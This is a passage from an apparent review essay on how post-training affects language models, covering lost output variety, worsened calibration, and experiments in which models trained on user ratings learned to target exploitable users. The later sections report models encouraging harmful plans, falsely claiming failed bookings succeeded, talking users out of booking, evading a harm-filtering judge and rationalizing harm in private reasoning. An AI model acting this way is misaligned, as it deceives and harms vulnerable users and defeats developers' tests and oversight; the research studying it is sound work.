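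Olmo 3 is an imperfect test of approval training, since a language model judged some of Instruct's preference pairs. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of optimizing against a reward model. They used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to further train Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already post-trained. The average number of meaningfully different replies to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. In a 70-billion-parameter model, which started with less variety, it fell from 2.95 to 2.31. So optimizing for predicted approval can remove a lot of variety by itself, even if SFT has often removed most of it already.

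### Whether instructions can bring back a lost perspective

A narrow default does little harm if users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat as long as it offers a different one to someone who says they are vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training damages a model's ability to adapt in this way, which they call steerability.

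The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions where cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural divide. They trained copies of three models towards one side or the other on six such divides. They used SFT for all three models, and also DPO for one and RLHF for another. They then asked new questions, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with an instruction to answer according to one side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

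Before this training, the models were highly steerable. With SFT, they began choosing the trained side on almost all neutral questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more gradually, and it also declined on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further. When steering failed, the models gave the trained side's answer whichever side the instruction named.

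The models understood the instruction and refused to follow it in only a small share of the failures. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing one side and asking the models only which answer matched it. The models usually failed this test on the same questions where steering failed. The researchers then trained the most affected Llama models on these matching questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The matching questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, which may explain part of the recovery, but the ability was evidently easy to restore.

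The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. Some models that no longer chose the other side's answer from a list could still argue for it, though further training weakened this ability too.

This is an absolute worsening, because the models lost an ability they had before training. It would hurt users who want an answer from the other side's perspective, who may well be a minority. But the training signal was far more one-sided than a real assistant's, which covers many tasks and values at once. SFT caused the same damage, so the experiment is better evidence against training on a single point of view than against approval training in particular.

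### Evidence that approval is not the main cause

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, an early post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI models by asking them for random numbers. A model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples strongly favoured 97 on one prompt, but a later model trained with RLHF didn't. Across several prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the other models.

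This is weak evidence. The test used only a few prompts and measured only how uncertain the models were about the next token. The model that favoured 97 had also learned from people's ratings, though not through reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that a model can have many choices at every word and still end every story the same way, and reported that the RLHF model wrote far more uniform poetry. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports this distinction, finding that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in single tokens differently from variety in whole outputs.

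A better objection is that much of a base model's variety is useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models for 32 programs on each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. They counted only programs that ran without errors, and treated two programs as different only if they produced different results. By this measure, models trained on preferences were more varied than either SFT or base models. A larger share of their working programs were duplicates, but they wrote many more working programs. For example, a model whose 24 working programs produce 12 different results is more varied by this measure than one whose eight working programs produce seven.

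Models also lose variety when they are trained using a program that checks their answers instead of human approval. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, going through the training set 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its first-attempt success rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were.

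Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. The model tries each problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem can't expand the set of problems the model can solve, but it can concentrate probability on the most common solutions. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

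Rare correct answers can disappear even when training doesn't use human approval. Training for approval may still narrow a model's outputs more than training on answers checked for correctness, because reward models seldom give two acceptable replies the same score.

### Methods that preserve variety

If the training objective favors a narrow model, developers can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reply. It then raises the rewards of good replies that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good replies equally probable at the optimum. On creative questions, models trained with MARA gave more kinds of reply than models trained the standard way, and their replies scored higher on a reward model not used in training.

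Li and colleagues developed DARLING, a method that multiplies each reply's quality score by a measure of how different it is from the model's other replies. With DARLING, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.49 different replies per prompt instead of 2.08, and its replies scored better on every quality benchmark. When the researchers asked the original 70-billion-parameter model four times where to shop for a leather wallet, it recommended Amazon every time. After training with DARLING, it named three different brands.

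*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the model numbered roles and rewards it for good replies in each role that differ from those in the other roles. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. Without a role, the model behaves normally, which suits questions with only one right answer. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, and penalize the model for departing from that mix. In preliminary tests in two settings, this method moved the model closer to the target mix. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovers variety after training by restoring some of the network's layers to their pretrained state.

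Outputs that score higher for variety may still be alike in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity.

These methods also depend on the reward to identify the good replies. Suppose ten replies to a prompt score above MARA's threshold, and one of them is dangerous. MARA would make the model give the dangerous reply 10% of the time, whichever reply scores highest. Standard training with a small λ would make the model give it almost every time if it has the highest score, and almost never if a safe reply does.

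### From less variety to more fragility

If 1,000 users each have an independent 1% chance of getting a bad answer, 10 of them will get one on average. If they all get the same answer instead, and it has a 1% chance of being bad, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 users get a bad answer.

| | Independent errors | One shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bad answers | 10 | 10 |
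| Chance that nobody gets a bad answer | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of 30 or more bad answers | Less than one in a million | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 bad answers | Practically zero | 1% |

If the harm from errors adds up, shared and varied answers are equally bad on average. Shared answers are worse if harm grows faster than the number of people affected. For example, when 1,000 programmers copy the same security flaw, one attack works against all their programs. But a shared error is also easier to find and fix, because one person's report identifies the problem for everyone.

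Mode collapse on a single prompt gives many users the same error only if they ask much the same thing. Kirk and colleagues' models still wrote different summaries of different posts, so 1,000 users with different questions won't necessarily share an error. But they may if one flaw, such as a reward model's preference for confident answers, affects all the answers they get.

Narrowing can also turn occasional failures on any prompt into near-constant failures on a few prompts. Suppose a reference model gives a bad reply 1% of the time on every prompt. The reward model scores good replies 0.5 higher than bad ones on 99.9% of prompts, but scores bad replies 0.5 higher on the other 0.1%. With λ = 0.05, bad replies almost disappear from the 99.9%, but rise from 1% to 99.6% on the rest. The overall failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and nearly all the remaining failures occur on the prompts where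 the reward model favors bad replies.

In this example, as the hypothesis predicts, the model fails less often overall but does worse than before training on a small share of prompts. As with sycophancy, however, this happens because a small λ magnifies reward error, not because the prompts are rare.

Narrowing removes many bad outputs. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers, and attributed the rest to the removal of wrong ones. The share missing among correct answers was less than 10% on one set of programming tasks, 57–64% for mathematics, and 83% for following precise instructions. Training therefore removed mostly errors on the programming tasks and mostly legitimate alternatives in instruction following.

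Karouzos and colleagues also found signs of repeated errors. Taking the most common of 16 answers normally improves accuracy because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. On school mathematics problems, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On questions that test common misconceptions, it made every model less accurate because the models tended to converge on the misconception. The researchers conclude that mode collapse amplifies an error when the dominant answer is wrong. But since accuracy fell for every model, this result doesn't show that post-training created the problem.

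This experiment comes closer than the others on variety described so far to linking narrowing with fragility, but it concerns wrong answers to test questions. None of these experiments graded how harmful the replies were. A direct test would sample many replies to each of a large set of unusual prompts, before and after approval training, and grade the harm in each reply. If narrowing concentrates harm, more prompts should lead to severe failures nearly every time after training, even if the average failure rate falls. Researchers could then train a second model against the same reward model to the same average quality, using a method that preserves variety. If the second model failed this consistently on fewer prompts, the loss of variety would be at least part of the cause.

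## Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it with low confidence. Post-training often makes low confidence a less reliable sign of error, which could matter most on rare inputs, where wrong answers may be more common.

### Measuring calibration

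The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

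Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, such as the probability of the letter B on a multiple-choice question, or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The stated percentage is itself generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

How confidence is measured makes a large difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 6 points with token probabilities, but 39 points when the researchers showed the models each option separately and asked for a percentage. Part of the difference arises because percentages for separate options don't have to add up to 100.

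### From GPT-4 to later models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The two models had similar average scores on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so post-training seems to have changed confidence much more than accuracy. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

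Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found larger losses in newer models. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using token probabilities. They ran the post-trained models with and without the chat format to separate its effect from that of training. Average ECE rose from 6 points to 19 without the chat format and to 22 with it, so training accounts for most of the loss. The format adds to it partly because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. When the same answer appeared in the model's turn instead of the user's, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked for it.

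Post-training can also improve calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Calibration was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three, including one where ECE fell from 22 points to 8.5. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened many calibration measures on multiple-choice questions but improved some measures on other questions.

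### Human approval or any reward

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by lowering its confidence. Pretraining should make such easy improvements. The same argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, which also trains a model to predict text, but not to training that maximizes a reward.

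Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. If the model instead earns one point for each correct answer and gives A with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, where the model always answers A but is right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty with λ = 0.1 would hold the probability of A to about 92%, which is still far too high. This calculation doesn't depend on human approval, so a program that checks answers would create the same pressure.

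Experiments mostly support this account. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. By this measure, base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the SFT version stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also went through DPO did not. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT alone can significantly degrade calibration. Base models, which have had no post-training, also became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering, because their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in too few of the samples.

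Training for human approval may separately push models toward confident language. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score to one copy of each reply and a low score to another. The reward models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was bad. This doesn't prove that human raters like unjustified confidence. Preference data seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models may have been reacting to an unfamiliar format.

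The effect on trained models is also less clear than the reward models' bias suggests. Leng and colleagues report that standard RLHF worsened calibration, but in their detailed results for Llama 3 8B, the RLHF model had a lower ECE than the SFT model in nine of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics problems with reasoning, for example, ECE fell from 44 points to 26, but only because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The model's stated confidence seems to have stayed close to 100%.

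Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found the same pattern in training that did not use human approval. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then asked the model for its confidence on these questions and on six unfamiliar datasets. The last row of the table shows a second model, which they rewarded both for correct answers and for stating its confidence accurately.

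| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence on every question, since the average squared error of its confidence almost exactly equals its share of wrong answers. Accuracy on the trained task still rose enough to reduce ECE. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse. Training on mathematics gave a similar result.

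These results suggest that much of the loss comes from optimizing any reward that ignores confidence. Training for approval probably adds to the loss when reward models favour confident replies. The measured loss also depends on how researchers elicit confidence, but that doesn't explain the gap Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between base and post-trained models, because they gave both the same prompts.

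### Repairing calibration

Damani and colleagues' second reward subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If the model states confidence q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. When the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20.

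This nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it cut ECE to about half the base model's, but a gap of 21 points remained.

RLHF can include a similar correction. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. They also tried a simpler method that keeps the original reward model. It raises the reward for high confidence when a reply scores above the recent average and lowers it when the score is below average. This method gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 5 points on common-sense questions, compared with 17 after standard RLHF. But on mathematics problems that the model had to answer without reasoning, it was right only about 10% of the time, and its ECE was still 80 points.

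Developers can also restore calibration after a model has been trained. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied four models trained with RLHF or DPO. The researchers attribute the models' overconfidence to the same sharpening that reduces output variety. Training concentrates probability on preferred replies, and they argue that this carries over to the answer letters A to D. Fine-tuning on the answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions cut ECE from 14–20 points to 2–7 on similar questions, and from 9–13 points to 2–7 on a separate science exam. The quality of the models' ordinary replies changed little, but the researchers tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions.

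Some of these repairs may work because post-training leaves useful information about confidence inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in base models' internal activity that corresponds to confidence. Shifting the post-trained versions' activity along the same direction changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested.

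### Calibration in 2026

Recent models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 new multiple-choice questions and scored each model by the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, and the worst scored 0.367.

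Some of the questions were nearly impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The better models lowered their confidence on these, often by more than necessary. So post-training doesn't always make models overconfident on unfamiliar questions. But the results don't include the base models for comparison, so they don't show whether training preserved calibration or restored it.

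Other tests found large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers with about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the straightforward version of the same test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model greatly overestimated its chances, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. Open research problems are a good example of rare questions, but the study covered only one model in one field.

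### What an average hides

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, all with 95% confidence. It is right on 95% of the 9,900 common questions and on 40% of the 100 rare ones. Overall, it gets 9,445 questions right, or 94.45%. All the answers fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.55 percentage points, while the gap between confidence and accuracy on rare questions is 55 points.

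The ECE could even be zero if the model were right on about 95.6% of the common questions, because slight underconfidence there would cancel the overconfidence on the rare ones. Adjusting confidence scores without looking at the questions wouldn't fix this overconfidence. In the original example, it would lower every score from 95% to 94.45%, which brings the ECE to zero but leaves a gap of more than 54 points between confidence and accuracy on rare questions.

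A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each chosen group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medical questions as an example. But someone has to define the groups beforehand, which is difficult for kinds of prompts nobody anticipated.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method for finding groups of questions on which a model is overconfident or underconfident. The method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors among neighbours. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they often found groups that the overall average concealed. In the worst groups, correcting confidence group by group worked better than adjusting all scores by one rule. However, the method needs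 enough similar questions to average over, so it could still miss an isolated kind of prompt.

### Rare questions before and after training

In several studies, models' confidence did not fall when the subject became less familiar. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend Amazon products and checked whether those products were in the catalogue. For users whose target product was popular, 52% of a Mistral model's recommendations were in the catalogue, compared with 28% for users whose target was obscure. For a Claude model, the share fell from 50% to 40%. Average confidence hardly changed, so expected calibration error for the obscure group reached 59 points for Mistral and 35 for Claude.

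*Popular but Wrong* (2025) suggests why. When a model fails to recall a fact, it tends to confidently name something more famous than the right answer. Adjusting confidence for popularity cut average expected calibration error from 36 points to 5. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 45% when models chose obscure options and 3% when they chose popular ones, but confidence stayed between 54% and 59%.

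These results don't show that approval training caused the confident errors on rare subjects. The tendency to name famous things could easily come from pretraining, where famous names appear more often. Base models may also be badly calibrated on rare questions. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a group of questions makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining data. If it makes up only a millionth of the data, correcting the model's confidence on it would barely reduce the training loss.

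Damani and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it shows that calibration on unfamiliar tasks worsened in absolute terms after training. But the training rewarded correctness rather than human approval, and the unfamiliar tasks included ordinary school mathematics. The multilingual study compares calibration before and after training, including in Yoruba, but the training was supervised fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues' models had gone through approval training, but they were better calibrated (had lower ECE) on the separate science exam than on the main test, perhaps because the exam was easier. None of these studies compares rare and common questions in the same model before and after approval training.

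### Why confident errors do more harm

A company might have a person review every answer in which the model states less than 80% confidence. In the example with 10,000 questions, suppose the model stated 40% confidence on the 100 rare questions before approval training. The reviewer would see all of them and could correct the 60 wrong answers. If training raises the stated confidence to 95%, all 60 errors reach users, so the harm from rare questions increases in absolute terms even though the model is no less accurate than before.

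Loss of calibration also deprives users of a warning. Someone who reads a confident answer about a drug interaction may act on it, when a stated uncertainty might have led them to ask a pharmacist. Asking the model again gives little protection if its answers have also become less varied, because it will tend to repeat the same one.

The recommendation study tested a safeguard of this kind by withholding recommendations when the model's stated confidence was low. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and threshold, the largest reduction in the share of invented products among the remaining recommendations was 1.65 percentage points, and the median was 0.02. In 18 cases, the share rose. A stricter threshold can't solve this when confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In the example, any threshold above 95% would send all 10,000 questions to the reviewer.

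## Experiments in which a small minority of users reward harmful answers

If a small group of users approves of harmful answers, an assistant trained on everyone's approval might learn to harm that group while treating everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Of the experiments described so far, theirs comes closest to producing the model the hypothesis predicts, which behaves well with nearly everyone and very badly with a few.

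### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies have a commercial reason to train on user ratings, which cost nothing to collect. But a thumbs up or down applies to a single reply, while standard RLHF needs comparisons between replies. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from examples individually labeled good or bad.

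The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. They counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and began the next round with the updated model. They continued until the ratings levelled off.

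The conversations covered 28 topics in four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | Topics | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
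| Action-advice | 8 | A user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | 4 | A user's question reveals their politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that favoured the harmful behaviour. Before training, the model had behaved properly almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it began giving harmful replies, which then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medication from her workplace. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

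The model became worse in absolute terms, but this shows only that a model can learn what all its users reward. The runs that mixed these users with others who gave sensible feedback are more informative.

### When 2% of users were exploitable

Williams and colleagues ran the version with mixed users in therapy-talk, where real users would probably differ most. The model could read notes about each simulated user, similar to the memory feature in some assistants. Exploitable users, who rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans, had notes implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were described as independent and rewarded advice that helped them change.

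Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to harm them while behaving properly with the other 98%. In one example, the model responded to two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in the character traits in his notes. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model encouraged him to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

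The model became worse in absolute terms for the exploitable users, and the remaining harm was concentrated among them. The researchers saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share of exploitable users shrank, and they write in a post with the same title as the paper that the amount of harm done to these users hardly depended on that share.

### Why the model harmed the exploitable users

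The exploitable users rated harmful replies more highly, so the model's harmful behaviour came from errors in the reward, not from the shortage of protective resources that HOT describes. If the prompt shows which kind of user is asking, a model earns the highest average rating by giving each group the replies it rewards, however small the group.

The steady level of harm is further evidence against HOT. If exploitable users were harmed because they were rare, they should have been harmed less as they became more common.

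Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of exploitable users in the data matters more than their share. They point out that a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. The researchers' method of selecting conversations may also have given these users extra weight. By default, they drew 160 conversations per topic in each round and kept the 10 best and 10 worst. If 2% of the 160 involved exploitable users, that would be about three conversations. If all three ranked among the 10 best, they would make up 30% of the positive examples.

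### How clear the cues have to be

The notes about gullibility made exploitable users easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, this time making half of the users exploitable.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. In another version, the model had no notes, and the opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did so easily after two.

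When the opening messages were identical, the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users. It could therefore target exploitable users without notes about them, but it also gave harmful replies to many users who wouldn't have rewarded such replies.

Weak cues would probably work less well if exploitable users were rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from an exploitable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If half of all users are exploitable, any cue that is more common among them is enough, but if only 2% are, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes could easily meet that threshold, but a slightly needy tone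 might not.

The 2% result therefore depends on a clear cue, and the tests of subtle cues all used a much larger exploitable group. It's unclear whether a model would learn to target a tiny minority that it could recognize only from subtle cues. Assistants that remember months of conversation may have much better evidence about their users than one opening message provides.

### Safety data and filtering

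Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues mixed two public datasets of safe and unsafe replies into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced harm only slightly, and only in some settings.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the positive examples. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in some runs they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and the benefits of different versions didn't always add up when they were combined.

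In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. Among the replies that passed the filter, slightly more indulgent ones earned higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from that difference to replies far worse than any it had trained on. By the end of training in therapy-talk, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation.

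In the booking-assistance and action-advice experiments, the judge often didn't recognize the harm. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one person who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles could be tiring. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since each fix leaves the incentive in place and the next form of manipulation may be harder to detect.

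These results are strong evidence that removing the worst examples isn't enough when the ratings still favour bad replies. They don't rule out that a better filter could work. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one might catch subtler manipulation, but the trained model could still extrapolate from mild examples to worse behaviour.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

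Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two public measures of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how far a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much a model's feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

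| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that harmed 2% of its users scored about the same as the original. The model trained with extra safety data scored better than the original on every test, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. A developer relying on these scores would have considered that model the safest of the four.

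The tests missed the harmful behaviour because their prompts didn't contain the cues that trigger it. Sampling real conversations would work better, but only about 2% of users are exploitable, so 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the model harmed every exploitable user, the average rate of harm would be only about 2%.

A better test would repeat the standard prompts with notes describing vulnerable users. In comments under their post, the researchers guessed that this would produce much worse scores. They also thought it would be practical for a developer to run such tests periodically on every user's stored notes, though the tests would probably miss some harm. But testing with invented notes requires guessing the relevant trait, and few testers would think to try a trait such as liking red.

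Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When a trained model reasoned in a private scratchpad before replying, it occasionally described exploiting the user's weakness, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

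### Other models and another training method

Williams and colleagues also trained three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased substantially in all of them, even though the researchers had tuned the training less. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama, but the evidence that a model can target a 2% minority of users comes from Llama.

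Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the experiment to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the four settings and made half of the users exploitable. Their training method compared five replies to the same prompt, so it could reinforce a harmful reply only if one appeared among those five. Williams and colleagues had instead picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool.

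The experiments measured how much more harmful each model became with exploitable users than with others. Larger models tended to show a smaller difference in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but a larger one in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72).

To explain the reversal, the researchers gradually made action-advice more like therapy-talk. When they told the model that it was a therapist, larger models no longer tended to do more harm. Larger models became clearly safer only after the researchers also described the user's vulnerability in the prompt and removed differences in writing style between the groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting users who want validation.

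Earlier safety training gave vulnerable users some protection from the effects of later training. In therapy-talk, two base models with about 7 billion parameters became as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which they say made harmful replies too rare for the later training to reinforce.

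Models could also earn high ratings safely. In both advice settings, asking the user a question raised the predicted approval, while refusals and referrals to professionals lowered it. Exploitable users therefore create an incentive for harmful answers, but some models don't act on it. Most of the seven safety benchmarks examined couldn't predict which models would. Sycophancy scores were a strong predictor in action-advice but not in therapy-talk.

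### Simulated users and paid annotators

All these users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful step in action-advice always had a good experience at first. The experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so or how consistently.

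Eshuijs and colleagues found that a second language model often disagreed with the one that simulated their users' ratings, which suggests that such ratings depend on which model produces them. They say it is still unknown whether the results would hold with real feedback. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o used real thumbs-up data, but it was a product release without experimental controls.

Standard RLHF also differs from these experiments in that it usually relies on paid annotators. The model normally has no information about the person who will judge a reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But when annotators talk to the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, the conversation reveals something about them. The evidence that models learn to target a minority of users therefore applies most directly to assistants trained on their own users' feedback.

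### Mistakes that convince human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators to test for shared weaknesses. They compared SFT models with RLHF models trained from them, using questions about long passages and programming problems. For each question about a passage, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

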